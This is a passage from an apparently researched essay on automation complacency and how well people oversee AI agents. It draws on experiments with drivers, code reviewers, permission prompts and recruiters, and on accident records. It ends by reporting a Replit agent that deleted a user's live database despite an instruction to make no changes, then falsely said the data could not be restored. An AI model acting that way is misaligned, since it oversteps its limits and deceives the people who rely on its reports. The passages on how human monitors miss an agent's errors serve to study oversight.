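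In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers had only brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked by itself. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. In the other two experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle. The 76 drivers got warnings when they looked away too long, and 60 of them also had training on the car's limits, including a video in which it failed to detect an obstacle. With the warnings, drivers looked at the road much more, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the obstacle. Reminders to hold the steering wheel made no clear difference, as nine of 30 drivers crashed with them and seven of 30 without.

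According to Victor and colleagues, these drivers had seen the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. Several said afterwards that they had trusted the car, some because it drove smoothly. One said the way it kept its speed and distance "just felt stable". This is close to the mistake that worries critics of steady agents, because keeping a constant distance from another vehicle is no evidence that a car can recognise a rubbish bag.

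Inattention remains a possible factor, though. In the final experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed had glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), a follow-up on 54 of the drivers, found that those who crashed had tended to behave differently earlier in the drive. Some had looked at the road too little, while others had stared at it too fixedly or responded slowly to the warnings. After the event, drivers who had crashed rated their trust in the car at about 6.2 out of 7 and the others at about 3.8, but someone who has just failed to brake has a motive to remember trusting the car.

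The experiments also did not include a car that drove erratically for comparison, so they cannot establish that smoothness caused the crashes. They do suggest that a visible error is not enough to restore vigilance. For 16 drivers, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive. Six did nothing, and 15 minutes later five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag. However, all the participants knew that they were on a test track with staff in the car, and a few said that hitting the object had not seemed dangerous.

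### Attention that wanders and trust that stays put

Complacency theory predicts that people's minds will wander more when they trust the machine more. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) tested this in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* with 16 people who supervised a simulated drone as it steered around obstacles. On one day the autopilot chose the wrong side for 27 of 67 groups of obstacles, and on another day for five. About every two minutes, participants answered a question on a second screen about where their attention had been.

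Participants trusted the better autopilot more, rating it 3.8 out of 5 against 2.9 for the worse one, but their minds did not wander more while they supervised it. Under both autopilots, thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. People whose minds had wandered had smaller pupils and found the task less demanding, both of which suggest that they were less engaged.

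They also caught a similar share of errors from the better autopilot (92%) and the worse one (87%). (The paper's text assigns these figures to the wrong conditions, since it reports that people caught 23 errors on a day that had only five.) The experiment was small, and participants had to click to acknowledge every manoeuvre, which may have kept them alert. Even so, it gives reason not to attribute all lapses to trust. An overseer bored by a long shift might lose attention just as fast with an agent that makes obvious mistakes.

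Trust responds to evidence less than one might expect. In a 2025 experiment by Holland and Neyedli, reported in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, 80 people judged whether pictures contained more orange or more blue, with advice from a computer. The colors were split 51 to 49, so the advice mattered. The computer's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 300 pictures for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants learned the right answer after every picture and rated their trust after every ten.

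The ratings stayed flat in both groups. People who had started with perfect advice trusted it more throughout, even though by the end it was no better than a coin toss. Their accuracy also followed the computer's more closely than that of people who had started with poor advice, which suggests that they kept relying on it. The good start seems to have kept their trust high despite the computer's later errors. This fits Langer's idea of a commitment made early, and it gives reason to doubt that overseers will notice when a previously good agent deteriorates.

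Other experiments give a more hopeful picture. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed data from students who identified ships with the help of a computer. After each ship, students learned whether the computer had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. On average, their estimates did move towards the computer's true reliability, but they lagged behind it and gave a lot of weight to the latest result. One standard model of such learning is the delta rule,

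R_new = R_old + α (outcome − R_old)

where R is the estimated reliability, the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an error, and α sets how fast the person learns. Take someone with an estimate of 95% and an α of 0.1. One error brings the estimate down to 85.5%, and ten correct decisions bring it back to 94.9%. For such a person, one bad merge is forgotten after ten good ones.

The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look, because the experiments asked different questions. The students had to predict the computer's next decision, so they had to attend to its recent record, while Holland and Neyedli asked whether people could trust the system in general. Someone might well revise a prediction without changing their general attitude. In either case, people's beliefs are a poor guide to an agent that has just changed. Neither experiment measured how closely people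 were checking.

### The charge that complacency is a folk concept

Some researchers think that the word "complacency" should not appear in explanations at all. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004) call it a folk model, one that feels like an explanation because everyone already understands it. They object that such concepts replace one label with another, cannot be proved wrong, and are applied to situations for which nobody has tested them. NASA's definition for coding aviation incidents, quoted by Parasuraman and colleagues, illustrates the relabelling. It describes complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", so an investigator must now look for two other states of mind, which is difficult if the pilot has died.

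The objection is right about one common use of the word "complacency". An investigator who calls an operator complacent for missing a failure, and then blames the miss on complacency, is arguing in a circle. Merritt and colleagues raise the same problem with definitions that require an error to have occurred. A missed failure also doesn't show that the operator was watching too little, because even a diligent person with two other tasks will miss some. In the flight simulator, each fault was visible for ten seconds. A person who glanced at the gauges every 12 seconds and recognised every fault in view would catch about 83% of failures, while one who glanced every 30 seconds would catch 33%.

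As a remedy, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki proposed in 2000 to compare how often people look with how often they ought to look. An eye tracker can measure how often they look, and a model that weighs the drawbacks of looking against the consequences of missing something can estimate how often they should. Complacency then means looking less often than one should, whether or not one is self-satisfied. Under this definition, the claim that automation causes complacency can be wrong, and in some conditions it has been, because people with only one task monitored constant automation very well. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concept along similar lines in 2008, pointing to the experiments behind it.

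That defence justifies the concept of complacency but not every claim made with it. The flight-simulator experiments compared groups with each other but did not establish how often a sensible person would have looked at the gauges. Glancing at them every 30 seconds may have been too seldom, or the people who glanced every 12 seconds may have been overcautious. The experimenters set no points or penalties that would settle the question. The experiments do establish that people with steadier automation caught fewer failures, which is a finding about vigilance whether or not anyone calls it complacency.

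### From gauges to plans and code

People with nothing else to do caught nearly all the gauge failures because anyone who looks at an off-centre pointer can see that it is off centre. A reviewer can give a faulty patch full attention and still think it works. Extra attention should therefore help less with code than it did with gauges, and Bailey's finding that people monitor complex displays worse is consistent with this. The Volvo drivers are a closer comparison. They could see the object but had trouble deciding what they needed to do about it, and a reviewer who can see every changed line must similarly decide whether the change does what the task needs.

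The experiments also involved more time pressure than reviewing finished work does. The gauge fault vanished after ten seconds and the obstacle was three seconds away, but a finished patch can be reviewed the next day. People who review completed work can set aside an hour with no competing task, the condition in which steadiness made no difference. Few of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed watched agents in real time. Approving an agent's commands while writing one's own code is much more like the flight simulator, because it combines a manual task that needs constant attention with an automated one that usually runs without help.

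The automation in the constant-versus-alternating experiments failed far more often than the support agent in the thousand-request example. It missed between an eighth and nearly half of all faults, while the agent got three requests wrong in a month. With so few errors, an overseer could not tell whether the agent's failure rate was steady or changing. The experiments with a single failure or rare targets more closely resemble overseeing such an agent, and they suggest that the overseer will miss a good share of the errors regardless of how consistent the agent is.

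Participants in the flight simulator also had an independent source of information. The green light stayed on during a failure, but the gauge beside it was correct. An overseer who reads only an agent's closing notes has the equivalent of the green light without the gauge, and reading the notes more carefully would not help. The lesson of the gauge experiments applies only if the overseer can also check independent evidence, such as the account that remains after a merge or the result of a test that the agent did not write.

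None of these experiments varied how uniformly a machine behaved while keeping its errors the same. To do that for agents, an experimenter could give two groups of reviewers the same 200 patches with the same ten planted errors. For one group, every patch would follow the same sequence of steps and come with a note in the same format. For the other, the steps and wording would vary from patch to patch, regardless of whether the patch worked. If reviewers in the uniform group found fewer of the errors, consistency would be the cause, because the record, rarity and severity of the failures would be the same for both groups.

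## Experiments on people checking the work of AI systems

A reviewer can miss an AI's error by not looking closely or by seeing it without recognising it as an error. Experiments with AI systems give some idea of how often each happens, and a few also vary the AI's track record or the pattern of its mistakes.

### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent wrote functions for jobs such as merging class timetables or totalling members' bills, and participants had to run a set of automatic checks before submitting each one. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On another two it was wrong and failed the checks, with a comment that pointed to the problem. On the last two it had a silent defect: it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants were warned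 in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

In the billing task, for example, the silent defect was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund for the same member would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were usable results, or 39%. On 65 of the 71 tasks they did some checking beyond what the study required, but much of it, such as rerunning an old example or asking the agent to check its own code, could not have found the defect. On 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. They fixed the defect on 26 of these, failed to see what the evidence meant on five, and saw the problem but failed to fix it on four. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

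Checking too little therefore explains only some of the failures. Many participants checked the wrong thing, and knowing what to check takes skill. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate ones 39% and the six beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Slower checking may work better, but participants who found a defect then had to repair it, which may account for some of the extra time.

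Participants' confidence gave almost no warning of missed defects. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained. Only one of 12 people fixed the timetable defect, which merged classes that ran back to back, yet their average confidence was 4.1. Nine of 12 fixed the billing defect, with an average confidence of 4.5. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves about 0.9 points more thorough on the one they fixed. A manager would therefore learn more by asking reviewers whether they checked more carefully than usual than by asking whether they are sure.

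After participants learned how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but chose more relevant ones and understood the results better. One participant said the feedback suggested that "there might be a trap in the questions". Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Overseers at work rarely find out so quickly about the errors they miss.

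### One correct task later

Before the main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The experiment provided a rough test of this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Taken at face value, this means a single success undid the alertness created by a failure.

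The samples are too small to support that conclusion. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six. Those six always encountered the silent defect last in a round of three, when they may have been tired, while the other 12 encountered it second or third. The two groups also had different tasks, and only two of the six silent defects appeared in both. Some defects were about nine times as easy to catch as others, so an unlucky allocation of tasks could produce much of the gap. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for each task's average difficulty, but each average came from just 11 or 12 attempts, including the attempts being compared.

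(The published counts are also off by one. The overall results imply that participants fixed 14 defects after a visible failure, not 13. The reported p-value of 0.023 for a simple comparison of the groups matches 13 of 24 rather than 12 of 24, so the missing repair probably belongs to the larger group and does not weaken the result.)

A bigger problem is that 9% is too low for fading alertness alone to explain. People who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed it 39% of the time. If a failure makes people alert and a success lets the alertness fade, their rate should return to roughly 39%, not fall to 9%. Something else, such as harder tasks, fatigue or bad luck, probably lowered the six people's rate. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

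### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test of people who approve an agent's commands one at a time. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command could run.

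Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, the sampling error on the overall figure is only about two percentage points either way. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall is a difference between groups of people, not a measured change in anyone's attention over time. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether it randomized the command's position among the prompts. If the command appeared after a fixed number of minutes, the testers who had already dealt with 50 prompts would have been the fastest clickers, who might have approved it at any point. If its position was randomized, the fall would be good evidence that people become less vigilant over a session. Even then,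 the cause could be fatigue or the 50 harmless prompts, because testers grow more tired as they see more prompts.

If every tester had refused at the early rate, 83% would still have approved the dangerous command, so a long run of safe prompts can explain only a small part of the failure. Habits from earlier work with such tools may explain more. The setting may too, because testers worked in a special environment and had no project of their own to lose. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants similarly reported checking less because the tasks felt low stakes. The refusal rate may also understate how many testers noticed the command, since some might have approved it anyway to get on with the study.

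Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because a low human score supports its decision to have its coding tool rely by default on an automatic check instead of asking users to approve each action. It published the figures in the announcement of that change. The announcement calls the commands "clearly dangerous" without giving examples, so readers cannot judge how obvious the danger was. The outside vendor's role gives some protection against bias. People who approve commands all day plausibly miss most of the bad ones, but the exact rate may not apply to developers protecting their own work.

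### Recruiters with better and worse advice

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper by Dell'Acqua, varied how good the AI was, which neither of these experiments did. In it, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so each had a right answer. The experiment randomly assigned recruiters to receive no AI advice or advice that was right about 75%, about 85% or all of the time. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was. They also practised on eight applications with its help and immediate feedback, then judged 32 without feedback that counted towards a bonus of up to $20.

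The table covers those 32 applications and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The accuracy and time figures are the average for recruiters without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effects.

| AI advice | Recommendations followed | Right decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
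| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

The paper offers thin evidence for its main finding, that recruiters with the 85% AI made worse decisions than those with the 75% AI. The two groups' shares of right decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, the gap was about 0.2 points, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the adjustments.

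The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the worse AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the better AI. "Falling asleep" is a misleading name for this, because recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those with no AI. Those with the worse AI may have been slower because they had to weigh each recommendation against their own view. They did not open noticeably more sections of each application, so they probably spent the extra time thinking about the same information.

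Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, points out that the 85% AI would have done far better alone than with its recruiters, who brought the result down to about 74%. The published averages make it possible to estimate how this happened. If A is the share of right decisions, F the share of recommendations followed and E the AI's error rate, then the share of the AI's errors that recruiters overrode is

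D = ½ + (A − F) / 2E

This gives about 52% for the better AI and 95% for the worse one. Recruiters also rejected about 22% of the better AI's correct recommendations and 31% of the worse AI's. Because the better AI was right far more often than it was wrong, the correct recommendations they rejected outnumbered the errors they caught.

The 95% figure is suspiciously high for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, so the weaker AI probably made mistakes that were easier to spot. The gap between 52% and 95% therefore may not show that better AI makes people less vigilant. A fair test of vigilance would have planted the same errors in both sets of advice.

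Collins also objects that the groups received different descriptions of their AI. Recruiters were told that it had performed "very well" or "well", and that it had made "a few" or "some" mistakes. This wording might have affected them more than the AI's accuracy did. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the result for time.

Spending less effort with a better AI can also be sensible. In Dell'Acqua's theoretical model, a right decision is worth 1, and a person can guarantee one by checking, which takes a fixed amount of effort. If that effort is valued at 0.1 and the AI's advice has an 8% chance of being wrong, a person who skips the check loses 0.08 in expected accuracy but saves 0.1 in effort, so they are better off even though more decisions go wrong. This holds as long as all errors do about the same harm. They did for the recruiters' bonuses,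 but an agent that can delete records can make some errors that are much more harmful than others.

### Consistency with accuracy held fixed

A more accurate AI also leaves fewer errors to find, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this prevalence effect in people who label data. In one version of the experiment, where one item in ten was a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling more people's judgements did not help. So an experiment can isolate the effect of consistency only if it keeps the number of errors the same.

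*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports a closely related experiment, although it studied the pattern of an AI's errors rather than how the AI worked. Online workers played a factory game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. A worker who accepted Marvin's verdict gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. A worker who overruled it neither gained nor lost money. For some workers, Marvin was wrong about every object of one simple type, such as small circles. For others, its errors followed a more complicated rule, or did not always follow the rule.

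The regular errors were easier to handle. Workers gradually learned which objects to distrust Marvin on, and by the end nearly all made the best choice. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of the others, workers made the best choice only about half the time and improved little. Bansal and colleagues conclude that two systems with the same accuracy can lead to different results for their users.

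In this experiment, an AI that failed consistently was easier to oversee. This runs against the worry about consistent agents and fits Rabanser and colleagues' argument that engineers can work around an agent that always fails the same tasks. But the workers learned the result after every round and saw many errors. When an agent fails rarely and silently, its overseer gets no such feedback and sees few errors.

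The incentives may also have exaggerated the difference. When errors were scattered, accepting a verdict on an object outside the rule earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 1 cent, so workers lost very little by overruling it. When Marvin was always right about such objects, accepting earned 4 cents. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, some of whom may have tried and failed to learn the pattern.

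*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's reliance on an AI depends on which tasks it gets wrong, as well as how many. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram. It failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw errors on simple diagrams ($0.23 on average) and those who saw errors on complex ones ($0.25).

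People in this experiment responded only weakly to how often the AI failed. They valued a chance to use it six cents less after seeing five errors in ten than after seeing one. If the AI had kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, that chance would have been worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the AI. But both patterns of failure were equally regular, and Anthis and colleagues did not include an AI whose errors fell at random. They also measured willingness to use the AI rather than how closely anyone checked its work.

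*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports another experiment, which varied consistency within a single AI answer by including contradictory statements in some explanations. In preliminary sessions with ChatGPT, one participant had said that inconsistent answers to simple questions reduced their trust. But in the experiment, the contradictions appeared only in explanations of wrong answers, so participants who became suspicious would have been responding to evidence of an error as well as to inconsistency.

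The table sets out what each experiment varied.

| Experiment | What differed | Same number of AI errors? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Kind of error and what came just before it | Yes | Reviewed and repaired code |
| Anthropic | Number of earlier prompts | Yes, one planted command each | Approved or refused commands |
| Dell’Acqua | Accuracy and its description | No | Followed or overrode advice |
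| Bansal and colleagues | Regularity of errors | In some comparisons | Accepted or overruled verdicts |
| Anthis and colleagues | Error rate and which tasks failed | Yes, when comparing which tasks failed | Bid to use the AI |

None of these experiments measured how many errors people caught when an AI worked more or less uniformly but made the same errors. The flight-simulator experiments are still the closest to a test of steadiness. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors paper published in July, likewise notes that little earlier research compared different patterns of AI errors.

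There are hints that an agent's orderly manner can persuade people to accept its answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent that operates a web browser. Of the 31 attempts that ran to completion, 16 ended with a wrong result. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket contained only two. In a follow-up with another 12 people, those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. People found fewer errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps than with either of the two other summaries tested.

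A sensible sequence of steps is some evidence that an answer is right, so these participants had some basis for their judgments. The study did not include an erratic agent for comparison.

A research plan from May 2026 would have 200 people look for phishing messages with an AI's help, with some of them seeing long streaks of accurate verdicts before the AI makes a mistake. The study has no results yet. To separate the effect of the streak from that of the AI's overall accuracy, the researchers could give every participant the same number of verdicts and early errors, and change only the order. One group would see those errors spread evenly, while another would see them all at the start, followed by a long run of accurate verdicts. If the second group then missed more of the later errors, recent success would be the likely cause, because both groups would have seen an equally accurate AI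 for the same length of time.

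## Records of real use and of accidents

People in experiments know they are being studied and usually have nothing of their own at stake. Records of ordinary use avoid both problems, but researchers don't plant the errors in them, so nobody knows how many there were to find. Companies can count how often users approve, reject or interrupt an agent's actions, but different levels of attention could produce the same counts.

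### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic found in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

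One explanation is that people become less vigilant after hundreds of good sessions, so they stop reading commands and turn the prompts off. Under this explanation, they interrupt more only because they attempt harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Anthropic favours another explanation, that people change how they supervise. Someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once they turn the prompts off, they have to watch for trouble and step in.

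The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for Anthropic's reading than it seems. A new user might face ten bad commands, refuse six at the prompt and never interrupt. A year later, with the prompts turned off, the same user might face ten more and interrupt three. Interruptions would have risen from zero to three, while the number of bad commands caught would have fallen from six to three. Anthropic also reports interruptions per turn, not per minute, so the rate could rise simply because experienced users set longer tasks. Some interruptions are also unrelated to errors. In 7% of them the user had already received enough help, and in another 5% the user had changed the requirements.

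The rise in automatic approval also has several possible explanations. The curve covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automation from the start, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions. Comparing accounts with different amounts of experience therefore does not show that any one person became more willing to use automatic approval. Anthropic adds that the default setting at the time asked for approval of every action, so part of the increase may come from users changing the setting to suit their preferences.

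Other figures in the study are just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Well-calibrated trust and complacency would both produce that fall. Among outside customers who build on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. This may be because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, but people are still less involved where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

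To separate the two readings, Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time on tasks of similar difficulty and grade a sample of their sessions for errors, including errors nobody stopped. If users are becoming less vigilant, they should stop a smaller share of bad actions as they gain experience, whether by refusing or by interrupting. If they have only changed their method, that share should hold steady or rise, and the interruptions should come soon after the agent goes wrong. It would also help to know which users are interrupting, because the study gives the two rates separately and the extra interruptions could come from the sessions that still had manual approval.

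### What a 97% approval rate means

Until Anthropic began making automatic checks the default in August 2026, Claude Code's standard setting was to ask permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. In August, Anthropic reported a figure of 97% and took this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot show this, though it may well be true.

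Suppose an agent asks permission 1,000 times and ten of the commands are dangerous. A reviewer who refused those ten and nothing else would approve 99%. Now take two reviewers who each approve 97%. The first refuses all ten dangerous commands, plus 20 harmless ones that seemed slow or beside the point. The second refuses 30 commands at random and so catches, on average, 0.3 of the ten. Their approval rates are identical, but their detection rates are 100% and 3%. In general, if b is the share of commands that are bad, d the detection rate and f the share of good commands that the reviewer refuses, the approval rate is

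A = b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)

so A says little about d unless b is known. It does set a ceiling, because a reviewer cannot catch more bad commands than the total number refused:

d ≤ (1 − A) / b

If a tenth of all commands were bad, people who approved 97% of commands could have caught at most 30% of the bad ones. If only one in 100 were bad, they could have caught all of them.

Dangerous commands seem rare. When Anthropic ran its automatic safety check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The company could assemble only 52 real examples of agents overstepping what a user wanted. Dangerous commands are probably more common among permission prompts than among all actions, because some actions, such as reading a file, need no permission.

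The change from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Refusals fell from seven in 100 to three, but this may be because better models proposed fewer bad commands or because the mix of users or prompts changed.

The approval rate also leaves out every command that ran without a prompt. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run unprompted. These figures are much better evidence of reduced checking than the approval rate, because users can't review a command in advance if they never see it. Whether the reduction is a mistake depends on what the commands could damage. Skipping every prompt inside an isolated test environment, for example, carries little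 risk.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. They don't approve everything, but the higher rate for plans doesn't necessarily mean they read plans more carefully. People have preferences about the choices in a plan, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. If 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests needed changes, a user who judged both perfectly would reject them at these rates.

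Some harm gets past people who approve commands by hand. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database. This figure covers only flagged sessions, and calculating a detection rate would also require the number of harmful commands that users refused. The planted-command test provides a detection rate, with 13.6% of testers refusing, but these were paid testers who had no project of their own to protect.

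### A survey in which trust fell

Companies' trust in agents can fall as well as grow. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a sharp drop over one month in company surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either allowed some changes to live systems without human review or were building towards it. In August, that share was 56%. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

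The 56% combines the 32% who already allowed unreviewed changes, though only for certain low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% who hoped to do so within a year. The question also concerned changes that had passed automated tests, so a respondent might have lost confidence in the tests rather than in the agents. There was some reason to doubt the tests, since 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed and then failed in front of customers.

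The samples were small and self-selected. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents, and even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. The respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members, and the July survey used a separate group. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 53% of the August group and 44% of the July group, although the drop was even larger among them, from 88% to 61%. Companies seldom revise year-long engineering plans that quickly, so differences between the two groups probably explain part of the change. The surveys are weak evidence that trust can fall, and they do not measure how carefully anyone reviewed an agent's work.

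### A ship whose instruments agreed

Accident investigations give a detailed account of what the overseers saw and did, which usage statistics lack. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island in Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, traces the position error to a loose cable.

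About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna separated. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and ignores drift from wind and current. The receiver signalled the switch with a one-second chirp and two small abbreviations on its screen. The autopilot's software could not detect the change, so it steered by the estimates for more than 34 hours while the wind and sea pushed the ship west.

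The ship had an alarm for bad GPS data that sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. But the GPS was now doing dead reckoning too, with the same compass and speed readings, so the two positions matched whether or not they were correct. The officers had learned to recognise erratic GPS faults, because in earlier failures the map on the radar screen had jumped about and the alarm had usually gone off. This fault was steady, so it showed neither sign.

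The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the position from the GPS. The captain repeatedly visited and telephoned the bridge, but checked the same chart and map. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working and would have revealed the error. Two officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The depth alarm, which could have given perhaps 40 minutes' warning, was still set to zero, its harbour setting.

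The crew got better evidence in the last few hours. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where he expected one and assumed it was the right one, although it was probably another buoy 15 miles away. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but trusted the map more and did nothing.

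The autopilot manufacturer's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in "overseeing a faultlessly functioning system". The NTSB thinks the officers may have stopped using two independent sources because the GPS had proved reliable over three and a half years. That is plausible, but poor training and badly placed displays also contributed, and investigators could not compare this crew with one whose GPS had been less reliable.

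### A test driver and a television show

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked up about one second before the impact.

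The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When the software recognised the emergency, it delayed hard braking for a second by design, partly so that the operator could take over. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site.

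Uber had plenty of warning about both the software and the operators. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Yet the software could not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing in such places. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, although it checked its in-car videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem.

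The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the software in control. The show was already playing when the trip began, so the records don't show her attention fading during the drive. She may have become less attentive over the earlier trips, or she may have ignored the phone ban from her first week alone in the car. Footage of those trips could have shown which, but investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed any of it.

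### Deletions that nobody approved

On the ship and in the car, someone had the job of watching and could have seen that something was wrong. This was not true in two well-known cases of AI agents deleting databases.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had explicitly told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, which was false. Lemkin was already wary of the agent and had complained in public that it made up data and overwrote his code. But his instruction was only text in the conversation, and no mechanism enforced it.

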